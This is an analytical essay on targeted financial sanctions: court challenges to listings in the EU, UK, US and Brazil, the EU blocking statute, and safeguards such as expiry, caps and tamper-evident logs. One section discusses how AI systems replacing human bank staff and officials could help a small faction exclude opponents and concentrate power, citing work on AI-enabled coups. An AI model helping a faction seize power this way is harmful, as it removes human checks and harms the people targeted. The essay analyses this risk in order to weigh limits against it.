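The UN listed Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU copied the listing within days. He learned neither the reasons nor the evidence. The EU argued that its judges could not review the listing, because member states had to obey the Security Council.

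On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that EU law must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, and annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi. But the Court kept the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again on 28 November, a few days before the three months ended.

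In the second case, decided in July 2013, the Court ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough and supported by facts. If the listed person disputes the reasons, the authority must supply those facts, and the person does not have to prove his innocence. None of the allegations against Kadi met this standard, but the UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012. The US kept him on its own list until November 2014.

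Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, shareholders in Russia's Alfa Group, benefited from this standard. The EU listed them on 28 February 2022, citing their links to Putin and support for Russia's policies. On 10 April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled those listings. It found that the evidence might show some closeness to Putin but did not show that either man had supported the actions against Ukraine.

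Their money stayed frozen because the judgment covered only the Council's decisions up to March 2023, and the Council had since renewed the listings. In June 2023 it had also widened its criteria to cover leading businesspeople operating in Russia, a status that is much easier to prove than support for a war. A listed person can ask the court to include later renewals in an existing case, but an authority that regularly reviews its list can usually issue a new decision faster than a court can annul the old one.

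EU judges can also suspend a freeze before the final judgment, though they rarely do. In March 2023, almost a year after the Council listed the racing driver Nikita Mazepin, the president of the General Court suspended part of the measures against him so that he could negotiate with Formula 1 teams.

British courts apply a different test and give ministers more discretion. Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen and long-standing associate of Roman Abramovich, had been a director of the steel company Evraz. Britain listed him on 24 March 2022. He argued that the worldwide freeze on his assets was disproportionate to anything it could achieve, because he held no political office and could not influence Putin.

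The UK Supreme Court rejected Shvidler's appeal by four votes to one on 29 July 2025. The majority accepted that sanctions work through their combined effect on many people, so the government did not have to show that listing him would itself change Russian policy. It held that judges must assess proportionality themselves but should give ministers wide latitude on foreign policy. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the government had not justified such a severe restriction on a citizen who had done nothing unlawful.

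That reasoning makes individual challenges very difficult, because if each listing needs to contribute only a little to a collective effect, almost any prominent associate of a target can qualify. By the time of the judgment, nobody on Britain's Russia list had won such a challenge in court. EU courts also defer to the Council on policy, but a government with weak evidence is more likely to lose there.

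### The American lawsuits over the International Criminal Court

The US order against the Court also restricts Americans, because its ban on services can cover legal advice and evidence. Americans have challenged the order much more successfully than the listed officials have.

On 18 July 2025, Nancy Torresen, a federal judge in Maine, temporarily protected two Americans who work with the Court (*Order granting PI*, 2025). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the order covered only their speech-based services and did not remove the six foreigners then on the list.

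Judge Jesse Furman in New York ruled on the constitutional question twelve days later in *Rona v. Trump* (2025), a suit by two law professors. He found that the order regulates speech based on its content. Such a rule must survive strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show a compelling interest and a restriction no broader than necessary. The government failed that test. The ruling was permanent but protected only the two professors, as Just Security notes.

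Two US-based rights groups, Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN) and the Taxpayer Alliance Against Genocide, brought a similar case in July 2026. On 13 October Furman blocked the government from punishing them while the case continued, relying on his reasoning in the professors' case. He refused to hold the whole order unconstitutional, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*.

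The ruling of 23 November was far broader. The government may not punish any American for sharing evidence of Israeli war crimes with the Court, or information with Francesca Albanese and the three listed Palestinian groups, according to Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*, also reports that the bar is permanent. Its breadth may make it vulnerable on appeal, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that federal judges generally can't issue injunctions that protect everyone.

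American rights groups have filed another suit that goes beyond free speech, arguing that the sanctions exceed the president's powers and that the restrictions are too vague to follow and violate the religious freedom of the AFSC, a Quaker organisation, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

None of this restores a listed judge's bank card. Reuters' *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (2026) reported that Prost, Solomy Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou sued on 24 June 2026, in the first case to challenge the listing of the Court's judges. In their request for an injunction, published by the Open Society Justice Initiative (2026), they first argue that the sanctions go beyond what the 1977 emergency powers law allows. That law requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, and the judges say the Court has openly claimed the same jurisdiction since 2002.

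The judges also rely on a 2002 statute in which Congress listed ways for a president to respond to the Court, such as paying for a defendant's lawyers, but did not include sanctions. They also argue that the government took property without warning or a hearing and gave no specific evidence for its decisions. In November 2026 the court hearing their case refused to block their listings.

### Why being abroad matters

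The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Prost, whom the US listed for a judicial vote, therefore generally can't invoke free speech, although an American professor who wants to advise her can.

The case of Albanese, the UN expert and an Italian citizen, tests the limits of that rule. Her husband and their American daughter sued, and on 13 May 2026 Richard Leon, a federal judge in Washington, temporarily blocked the US sanctions against her (Sloan, 2026, *Federal judge blocks US sanctions against UN expert on Palestinian territories*). He held that free-speech protection extended to her because of her "extensive connections" to the US, including her daughter and a family home in Washington (JNS, *Federal judge temporarily blocks Trump admin sanctions on anti-Israel UN adviser*).

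Within weeks, an appeals court let the government enforce the sanctions again while the court considers the case. One of its judges, Gregory Katsas, cited the 2020 rule and suggested that her free-speech argument might fail entirely, according to JURIST's *US appeals court maintains sanctions on UN Palestine rights expert* (2026). He also thought that foreign policy and national security favoured enforcement in the meantime.

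Lower courts in the US have held that foreigners with property or a substantial presence in the country are entitled to due process, which in sanctions cases usually means notice and a chance to respond after the freeze. Two of the three judges had American bank accounts, but a ruling on those accounts would not necessarily affect the closed account in Europe or the cancelled credit card.

Listed parties inside the US have more protection, though it can come too late. OFAC froze the assets of Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, in February 2004. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that OFAC should have told the charity its reasons promptly and obtained a warrant before freezing its assets. The court left the listing in place because it thought better notice would not have changed the outcome.

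A foreigner's most promising argument may be that a listing exceeds the president's powers under the statute, since the limits on those powers apply whoever the target is. The Tornado Cash users won on the meaning of "property", without a constitutional ruling. Courts are much more reluctant to question whether an emergency exists, which is close to what the judges of the International Criminal Court need them to do.

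### The blocking statute

Foreign governments can make it harder for their own banks to comply with American sanctions. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids people and companies in the EU to comply, directly or indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in its annex, according to Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025). It also lets them recover damages and bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm it.

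The Commission can add the order against the Court to the annex. Once it adopts the change, the European Parliament and the Council normally have two months to object, and a single government cannot veto the change. The Commission adopted the addition of the renewed Iran sanctions on 6 June 2018, and it took effect on 7 August.

The licence that postpones most of the effects on the Court expires on 7 April 2027. To have the statute in force by then, the Commission probably has to act by early February, unless the Parliament and the Council agree in advance not to object. The practical deadline may be earlier, because OFAC can amend or withdraw a licence before it expires, and The Hague Insider wrote in November that the Netherlands had only weeks to secure the Court's payments.

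Two months before Trump returned to office, Human Rights Watch (2024) asked the Commission to prepare the statute. The European Parliament has also called for its use, according to *The Power and Responsibility of the EU to Protect the ICC* (Opinio Juris, 2025). On 20 October 2026, the Coalition for the International Criminal Court urged the Commission President not to treat the six-month delay as a reason to wait (*Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen*, 2026).

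The best argument for waiting is that the statute has worked badly. The case note *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland GmbH* says European companies "simply prefer to comply with the U.S. law", even if that means paying fines in Europe. They do so because the maximum fine in Germany is €500,000, while a bank that defies Washington risks losing access to dollars. *A Shield with Gaps*, from the TRT World Research Centre, a think tank belonging to Turkey's state broadcaster, makes the same objection to Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez's proposal to use the statute for the Court.

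In 2018, Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, soon after the US listed the bank again. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that the EU ban on complying with certain foreign laws applied even though no US official had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company need not explain why it ends a contract, but if the evidence suggests that it is obeying a law covered by the ban, it must prove that it had another reason. National courts must also weigh the losses the company could suffer in the US before forcing it to continue the contract.

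This would help a judge such as Beti Hohler more than the present law does, because her bank would have to justify closing her account. But the statute protects trade and capital movements between the EU and other countries, and a Slovenian's current account at a European bank may fall outside that protection. The Court fits the wording better because it has members and suppliers around the world.

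But fining European banks cannot replace American suppliers. According to Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), a Court official said that more than 90% of its work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the beginning of 2025. The statute would be most useful alongside a bank that can operate without dollars.

### Brazil and Alexandre de Moraes

Brazil's response to a US listing shows what a large country can do for one of its judges. On 30 July 2025 the US listed Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who was overseeing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro for an attempted coup. The US accused him of arbitrary detentions and censorship, and listed him under the Global Magnitsky programme, which it had created to target human rights abuses and corruption.

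On 18 August another justice, Flávio Dino, ruled that foreign laws and orders have no automatic effect in Brazil and that banks need a Brazilian court's approval to act on them. His case concerned foreign lawsuits over a mining disaster, but its relevance to Moraes was clear. The next day Brazil's largest banks lost about 42 billion reais in market value, because investors realised that obeying American law could now mean breaking Brazilian law, and vice versa.

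The banks looked for a compromise. Brazilian media reported that one of them cancelled Moraes's American-branded card and offered him one from Elo, a domestic network. That spared him much of the trouble that the judges in The Hague have had. He continued to work on the Bolsonaro case, and the court convicted the former president on 11 September, six weeks after the listing. Later that month the US also listed Moraes's wife.

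The US removed both of them on 12 December 2025, after President Lula and Trump had resumed trade talks. Moraes had spent 135 days on the list. The court ruling and the domestic cards helped limit the damage, but the removal came from a negotiation between governments. Slovenia, which also objected to the listing of its judge, has far less to offer in return for a removal.

### Time to block and time to remedy

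The table compares how quickly the cut-off began with how long it took for a court to rule or the authority to relent. "Same day" means the freeze was binding at once, even if a bank took longer to act.

| Who | Time to block | Time to remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa protesters, 2022 | First accounts within 4 days | About a week after the freeze | Most accounts reopened |
| Alexandre de Moraes | Same day | 4½ months | Removed after talks |
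| Francesca Albanese | Same day | 10 months | Blocked by a judge, revived on appeal |
| Applicants to the UN Ombudsperson | Varies by country | About a year from the application | Roughly 7 in 10 removed |
| Kimberly Prost | Credit cards at once | 15 months to a ruling | Still listed |
| Fridman and Aven | Same day | 25 months | Won, but later listings stood |
| Tornado Cash | Same day | 27 months | Court win, removal 4 months later |
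| Eugene Shvidler | Same day | 40 months | Lost |
| Yassin Kadi | Within days in the EU | 6 years 10 months | Won, then listed again; off the EU list after 11 years |

By the earlier estimate, well-run banks take about 26 hours on average to block a new name. Fridman and Aven waited 772 days for their first judgment, about 700 times as long. These are famous cases with expensive lawyers. Some listed people are quietly removed sooner, but others never find a lawyer, so the usual wait is not necessarily shorter than the table suggests.

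Remedies came fastest when governments changed their minds. Courts took longer, and people who won their cases seldom received compensation. British law allows damages only if the authority acted in bad faith. In the EU, the Iranian company Safa Nicu Sepahan was wrongly listed in 2011 and sought more than €7 million. It received €50,000, and the final judgment came six years after the listing.

### Freezing first and proving it within days

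A government that gives notice before listing someone may end up freezing empty accounts, given how much money MidFirst's customers moved in a single afternoon. Any reform that begins with a public hearing would fail against the people best prepared to move their money.

But secrecy only requires keeping the target unaware, so a judge could still review the listing beforehand. Under an EU procedure in force since 2017, a creditor can ask a court to freeze a debtor's bank account in another member state without telling the debtor. The judge generally has ten working days to decide, or five if the creditor already has a judgment. A government could seek approval for planned listings in the same way while it is still preparing the file.

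When waiting for a court's approval would be too slow, the law can allow an immediate freeze and require a court to confirm it soon afterwards. Britain does this with some restrictions on terrorism suspects. In an urgent case the Home Secretary can restrict a suspect's movements at once, but a court must begin to examine the decision within seven days. For terrorist assets, a 2010 law let the Treasury impose a 30-day freeze on reasonable suspicion, but required reasonable belief, a stronger standard, to continue it. Parliament replaced that law with the 2018 Act, which requires only reasonable suspicion for an indefinite freeze.

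The urgent procedure of 2022 rightly makes a listing lapse after 56 days unless someone confirms it, but its weakness is that a minister does the confirming. If a judge did it, delay would harm the government instead of the listed person, because the money would be freed if the government's file was not ready in time.

The volume of work looks manageable. If a judge needed two hours for each name, 11 judges working seven hours a day could review the 386 people whom Britain listed on 11 March 2022 in about two working weeks. Many were members of the same parliament, listed for the same vote or office, and a court could deal with them together. The hearings that follow, with lawyers on both sides and secret evidence, would take much longer.

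A judge who hears only the government may approve nearly everything. The American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance has approved the great majority of requests in most years, though its defenders say that officials drop or revise weak requests before a ruling. Having security-cleared lawyers argue for the absent person, as British courts do in cases with secret evidence, would reduce the problem.

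Faster hearings would help some people more than others. European judges eventually accepted Kadi's and Fridman's arguments, so a hearing within two weeks could have spared them years under sanctions. The International Criminal Court's judges might only have lost sooner, unless Congress or the courts had first given foreigners abroad more legal grounds to challenge a listing.

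## Could AI-run financial exclusion help a few people concentrate power?

Faster hearings would help people whom a government lists by mistake or on thin evidence. A government, or a group within one, might also list its opponents deliberately, to gain power or to keep it. The argument that AI makes this easier rests on four claims:

1. Rulers need many people to cooperate with them, and those people can refuse.
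2. Excluding someone from the financial system needs only a few people.
3. AI cuts that number further and removes the limit on how many names an authority can handle.
4. Exclusion is enough to weaken an opponent.

The claims come from research on coups, international finance and security law, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Do rulers need many people?

In the 1500s, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power that his subjects give him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, applies a similar idea to AI. Someone who tries to seize a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person. The report covers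 coups in general, so applying its argument to designation lists is an extension.

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, thousands of bank employees joined a national strike, and many branches stayed closed for weeks. Companies struggled to pay wages and customers queued for cash. The strike damaged the economy the generals had to run, though it did not bring them down. If AI agents had done most of the staff's work, the banks could have stayed open.

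Rulers usually get the cooperation they need, though, because they can pay for it and few people want to be the only one who refuses. One reviewer who leaves Grelkov's account open delays a freeze at one bank, but closing a banking system takes thousands of people acting together. So the first claim is true, but AI would remove a check that people seldom manage to use.

### Does exclusion need only a few?

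Listing someone takes few people because international payments pass through a small number of institutions. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that a bank joining a payment network gains most by connecting to the banks that already have the most connections. Those banks therefore attract still more, until they become "hubs" that others can hardly avoid. A government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

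To cut people off through a hub, a government needs a suitable institution as well as legal power over the hub. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging with the internet. American agencies collected large amounts of data from both, but while Washington could make banks cut people off, it had no institution that could make American web companies do the same. The EU had legal power over Swift but no equivalent of OFAC, so it could use that power only when all its members agreed on formal sanctions.

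The claim that exclusion needs few people is weakest here. By the earlier estimate, 17 to 46 people deal with Grelkov's name, but thousands of institutions treat the file as binding because regulators can fine them and courts will uphold the fines. If a small group took over the file without also controlling the courts and regulators, bank lawyers would soon ask whether the new names were valid. The group could use soldiers to force the banks to comply, but it would then need many people again.

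Having more people in the chain does not necessarily make it safer. In *The Law of the List* (2020), the legal scholar Gavin Sullivan studies the UN's al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, using interviews with officials, diplomats and judges and his own work as a lawyer for listed people. He devotes a chapter to the small team of experts who help the Security Council's committee run the list. Moiseienko, in *How UN Counter-Terrorism Sanctions Are Made*, quotes Sullivan's view that the UN had targeted people on "what appeared to be little or no grounds at all".

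De Goede and Sullivan (2016), in *The Politics of Security Lists*, point out that a court normally reviews one decision by one authority. Many security lists instead grow out of small judgements by police, intelligence agencies, banks and software, none of which looks decisive by itself. A listed person may therefore have nobody to sue for the result as a whole, and many people can take part in a listing without any of them knowing enough to object. This description fits sanctions lists less well than no-fly lists, because a director or minister signs each sanctions decision. It fits a bank's decision to close an account much better.

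### Does AI remove the limit on names?

Clive Rates, an accountant and Conservative candidate in Britain's 2026 local elections, makes the third claim in an opinion piece for the website ConservativeHome. He argues that regulators have always had to choose their cases because they lacked time, money and staff, and that AI removes this limit, so they could pursue every breach. Rates offers no data, and his main example is speeding fines, but the reasoning applies equally to an authority that lists people.

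Sullivan's *Law, technology, and data-driven security* extends his earlier argument to algorithmic regulation and automated decisions. *Money, Power, and AI* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) collects essays on how automated decisions give financial firms and governments new sources of power.

Russia's experience suggests that a government can list thousands of people without much help from AI. Rosfinmonitoring added 1,381 people to its list of "terrorists and extremists" in 2020 (Prokopenko, 2025, *The Kremlin Has Weaponized Western Financial Checks to Punish Russian Dissidents*). In 2025 it added a record 4,018, or about 16 every working day, according to an investigation by the Russian outlet Viorstka, reported by Radio Moldova. There is no public evidence that AI chose them. The number grew because the law now covers more offences, such as spreading "fake news" about the army.

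AI would make more difference where the law requires a written file on each target, as in the US, because the work of preparing and reading the files now limits the number of listings. An authority that needs hardly any evidence would gain much less, since it has little such work to save.

Banks' capacity to review alerts also limits the size of a list, because every new name produces false alerts. If an authority listed 100,000 people at once and standard matching produced five false alerts per name, the bank in the earlier example would face 500,000 alerts. Its 75 reviewers, each clearing 28 a day, would need 238 working days. If a language model removed 92% of the alerts, as in the Federal Reserve researchers' test, the same staff would finish in 19 days. The reduction might be smaller for people's names, but a list that would overwhelm a bank today could still become manageable.

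Some resistance from banks depends on the cost of compliance. A bill introduced in Hungary in May 2025 would have made banks look for foreign funding in the accounts of campaign groups and treat the groups' leaders as high-risk customers. *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space* (Reimer, 2026), a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, reports that the Hungarian banking association objected on technical and economic grounds, not out of concern for the campaigners. The association said that banks could not possibly comply and that rebuilding their systems would be expensive. If AI made such checks cheap, banks would lose their best reason to object.

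### Does exclusion weaken an opponent enough?

Russia also provides the most detailed accounts of life on a domestic list. The Insider's *Banking on repression* describes a blogger it calls Vladimir, who served a sentence for public calls in support of extremism and will stay on the list for eight years after his release. A bank told him he could have an account without a card, limited to 22,440 roubles a month, the minimum wage. His room costs 16,000 roubles, which would leave him about $80 for everything else. He applied for work as a porter and a security guard, but employers wanted to pay wages to a card in his name and feared trouble with the police.

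Russia froze only 245 million roubles belonging to listed people and organisations in 2024, according to Interfax's *Assets of listed terrorists, extremists totaling 245 mln rubles immobilized in Russia* (2025). Rosfinmonitoring added 3,245 people and organisations to the list that year. If all the money was theirs, it averaged about 75,500 roubles each, or roughly $800. Losing the chance of a normal job does far more damage than losing that amount.

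Listed people still find ways to live. Volunteers, friends and relatives supported Vladimir, but at times he had nothing to eat. Another listed man, whom The Insider calls Kirill, receives his salary through other people's accounts. Larisa Romanova, a lawyer who was on the list, recommends keeping savings in foreign cash outside the home.

These methods become riskier when the listing authority can see more payments. The Moscow Times (2025) described a Russian bill that would give Rosfinmonitoring direct access to data from Mir cards and the country's instant payment system from September 2026. This is the panopticon effect inside one country. If the agency can see that Kirill's friend receives a second salary every month, it can target the friend too, and AI would make such patterns easier to find. People could still use cash unless the state also restricted it.

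A government cannot arrest people, hold a parliament building or clear a street by freezing accounts, as the Ottawa protests showed. Freezes also did not stop the judges of the International Criminal Court, or Alexandre de Moraes in Brazil, from doing their jobs. Organisations are easier to weaken this way because they need to receive donations and pay staff and rent. An opposition party that cannot open an account may lose its employees even if all its leaders remain free.

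The third and fourth claims are also hard to reconcile. A group that wants power might only need to exclude the few hundred people who finance and organise the opposition. It would hardly need AI for that, since Britain used ordinary staff to list 386 people in a single day in 2022. AI would matter a great deal if the group had to exclude a million people, but those people would trade in cash, help one another and stop paying their loans, and the banks would lose customers. The group would benefit most from AI if it had tens of thousands of targets, or if it wanted to keep finding new organisers as the old ones dropped out.

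### A government acting abroad

The strongest evidence concerns governments that list people in other countries. Reuters found that the American sanctions on the Court's officials were partly meant to prevent future cases against Trump and his officials. To that extent, the sanctions are an attempt to weaken an outside check on people in power, so they are relevant to the argument even though the targets live abroad.

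Governments that control no hub can sometimes use a commercial one. Companies such as Dow Jones, LexisNexis and LSEG sell banks databases of risky customers, drawn partly from national terrorist lists and press reports. Prokopenko says the process is 95% to 99% automated. Reimer adds that automated searches, which AI has made more powerful, can pick up an unverified article in a country without a free press and attach a terrorism label to the person named in it. Banks have little reason to keep such a customer, because regulators fine them for missing a risk but, as Prokopenko points out, not for turning away someone harmless.

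International standards do little to correct this. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, checks whether a country freezes accounts properly, but not whether the people that country lists are terrorists. Dmitry Navosha, the Belarusian co-founder of a media company, complained to Britain's data protection regulator because Dow Jones had recorded, without context, that the Belarusian KGB listed him as a terrorist. He lost because the record was accurate and the regulator could not challenge a Belarusian decision.

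It is unclear how often people lose their accounts because of this. Reimer cites a survey by two lawyers of 34 Turks abroad whose assets Turkey froze in 2021 over alleged links to terrorism. They reported closed accounts and refused applications, and some said that the Turkish embassy had visited their banks. The Insider came to a different conclusion about Russia's list. Several listed Russians in the EU told it that their banks had asked no questions, and one moved to Germany and opened an account at a savings bank there. Kirill, who lives in Armenia, tried nearly 30 banks without success.

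These samples are tiny and probably overrepresent people with something to report. Their findings are compatible, though, if Russia's list does the most harm in countries whose banks work closely with Russia, while in the EU it is one of many warnings that a bank may ignore.

Foreign governments can also refuse to cooperate. Farrell and Newman expected this in 2019 because a state stays in a network only while it gains more than it loses, so heavy use of a hub to coerce others encourages them to build around it. They thought losing allies would hurt the United States more than losing rivals, because its European allies control important hubs or could set up alternatives. So far the record is mixed. Russia now relies on expensive intermediaries and bags of cash, and Brazilian banks found a domestic card for Moraes, but the EU has still not told its banks to ignore the sanctions on the Court.

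### A government acting on its own residents

Canada and Russia are very different examples of the domestic use of financial exclusion. In *Attorney General of Canada et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal found that the Canadian government had infringed freedom of expression. According to Canadian Lawyer, the police needed only a "bare belief" before accounts were frozen. The law firm Lenczner Slaght notes that no neutral body had to give approval before people's financial data was shared with the police, and that banks were "effectively deputized".

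The protesters had left long before the ruling, so the government had got what it wanted. But it gave up the emergency powers within days and did not use them against its electoral rivals. The Canadian case is therefore evidence that financial exclusion is quick and needs few people, but it shows little about whether exclusion helps anyone stay in power.

Russia uses its terrorist and extremist list against critics, including people it can no longer arrest. In November 2025 it added the political scientist Ekaterina Schulmann, who lives in Germany, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Designates Exiled Political Analyst Shulmann, Philanthropist Zimin as 'Terrorists and Extremists'* (2025). Inside the country, the list comes on top of arrests, trials and prison, and Putin had controlled the police and the courts for two decades before it grew so long. Russia's example therefore doesn't show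 how much financial exclusion would achieve without control of the police and courts. The list probably makes repression easier, because a charge over a social media post can now ruin someone financially before any trial.

### A faction that seizes the list

There is no well-documented case of a small group taking control of a designation list and using it to win power. In the nearest examples, control of the government came first. Myanmar's generals seized the state by force before taking over the bank accounts of the Open Society Foundations' local organisation. The Trump administration had already won an election when it gave Elon Musk's team access to the Treasury's payment systems in 2025.

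To use sanctions against its opponents, a faction in Washington would need to control only a few senior officials. Well-run banks would block a new name within about 26 hours, whereas courts usually take months to rule. If a struggle for power lasted a week, freezing the opposition's money in the first two days could matter even if a judge later overturned the freeze.

The 1977 US emergency powers law deals with threats from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest. Using it to list a rival party's treasurer would immediately look unlawful, and bank lawyers and judges would have good grounds to resist. British law gives a faction more room, because the Treasury can freeze the assets of people it suspects of domestic terrorism. In either country, the faction would already need a great deal of power to keep the courts, regulators and biggest banks on its side, or at least confused,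 for as long as it needed the freeze.

### The case for quick and precise sanctions

Weakening targeted sanctions would also do harm. Broad embargoes, such as the UN's on Iraq in the 1990s, harm a whole population that may have no influence over its government, whereas a freeze on 400 officials and companies affects far fewer people. Freedom House's *How to Make Targeted Sanctions Work* argues that targeted sanctions are among the few effective tools democracies have against authoritarian elites. The organisation, which campaigns for democracy, credits them with the release of political prisoners but says they work only when governments can enforce them. By that reasoning, a system that was slower or easier to evade would mostly help the rulers whom critics of concentrated power fear.

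Sanctions may also replace war, but this is hard to prove because nobody can observe what a government would have done without them. In 2022, Ukraine's allies refused to fight Russia and chose sanctions and weapons deliveries instead. The sanctions did not end the war, but they let governments respond strongly without sending their own troops, which was valuable if the alternative was a direct war between nuclear powers.

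Sanctions are only partly reversible. A minister can lift a freeze in a day, but listed people who have to persuade a court or an authority often wait years, and a freeze that long can end a career.

AI could make screening more precise and help outsiders find abuse. In the earlier example, better matching cut the number of people who wrongly lost access to their accounts from about 2,000 to about 160. Theodika's *Financial Transnational Repression Dashboard* flags suspicious listings, so that a bank need not treat every name in its database alike. Prokopenko proposes formal warning signs for whole countries, such as a list that grows by 300 names a month and on which one entry in ten is a child. Russia would come close on the second measure, since 341 of the names it added in 2025, about one in twelve, belonged to minors. Software can easily calculate such figures if a list includes dates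 of birth.

Listed people who cannot pay a lawyer could use AI to write a petition for removal. This helps less than it should, because OFAC has no deadline for deciding on petitions. If 5,000 people could each write a good one in an afternoon, the queue would grow unless OFAC also used AI to read them. Faster work benefits the listing authority on the day it publishes a name, but helps the listed person only when the authority chooses to answer. A deadline for decisions would let both sides benefit.

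### Which limits would block which claim?

Lawmakers could make quick sanctions harder to abuse while keeping their advantages. Six possible limits address different parts of the argument.

| Limit | What it makes harder | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second body | Listing someone with only a few people | EU governments and UN committees | The second body may approve everything |
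| Automatic expiry | Excluding an opponent for years | EU Russia list, British urgent listings | Authorities can renew hundreds of names together |
| Cap on listings per period | Using AI to list far more people | No major listing authority | Slows the response to an invasion |
| Guaranteed basic account | Driving someone out of work and housing | Partial versions in the EU and Russia | The allowance may be too small to live on |
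| Public reasons | Listing people on weak grounds unnoticed | EU and UK, partly the US | Courts may accept the reasons too readily |
| Tamper-evident log | Changing the list secretly | Website security certificates | Does not stop open abuse |

A second body is most useful when the first cannot control it. Interpol, the international police organisation, shows how much this independence can matter after a decision. Russia can ask it to circulate a "red notice" that tells other countries' police whom it wants. According to leaked files that Reimer cites, about 700 people appealed against Russian notices over ten years, and Interpol's independent commission cancelled at least 400 of the notices. People with hopeless cases may not have appealed, but more than half of the appeals succeeded, so many requests should never have gone out. In a domestic system, a judge would be a better second body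 than another minister from the same cabinet.

British courts might use the power cautiously. REDRESS's *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues* criticises the UK Supreme Court for deferring to ministers, whom the court credited with "superior institutional competence" to judge Russia listings. Publishing the reasons for a listing helps journalists and foreign courts, but a domestic court that trusts the minister will rarely question those reasons.

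A cap is the only limit under discussion that directly targets AI's effect on volume. France similarly caps the number of phone taps its intelligence services may run at the same time, so once they reach the limit they have to drop one target to add another. A cap of 2,000 names a year would have allowed the 1,764 US names that CNAS counted in 2025, but not the more than 3,000 in 2024. It would also have blocked much of the response to the invasion of Ukraine, unless the legislature could vote to raise it. A vote to raise the cap would bring many more people into the decision, which is the cap's purpose.

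A guaranteed basic account would help a listed person most, because it works even if every other safeguard fails. Since 2014 an EU directive has given legal residents the right to a simple payment account, though a bank may refuse if opening it would break money-laundering rules. The Court's judges are not under EU sanctions, so that right should have helped them more than it seems to have. Hüseyin Doğru is under EU sanctions and depends on the €506 a month that the Bundesbank allowed. Vladimir was offered Russia's version of this allowance, but such a guarantee helps little if the limit is low and employers will not pay into the account. A useful guarantee would cover an ordinary salary, rent and a working card, and the bank would report large or unusual payments instead of blocking everything.

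A tamper-evident log would help mainly against a faction that alters the list quietly. Each change to the list, *e*, gets a code, *h*, which a standard formula *H* calculates from the change and the previous code:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

If someone later deletes the 500th change, the codes no longer match from that point on, and anyone who saved an old code can prove that the record has changed. Web browsers have used public logs of this general type for years to catch false security certificates. OFAC already publishes its changes, but in ordinary files that it could replace.

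Lawmakers could combine several of these limits in the data file itself. Each new name would carry a digital signature from the listing authority, and banks would have to freeze the person's money for seven days. After that, the freeze would bind them only if a court had added its own signature. Banks' software could check both signatures almost instantly, so the first freeze would be as fast as it is now. If a faction captured the Treasury, its listings would lapse within a week unless it also captured the court. The law would have to protect banks that release the money on the eighth day, because otherwise many would keep it frozen out of caution.
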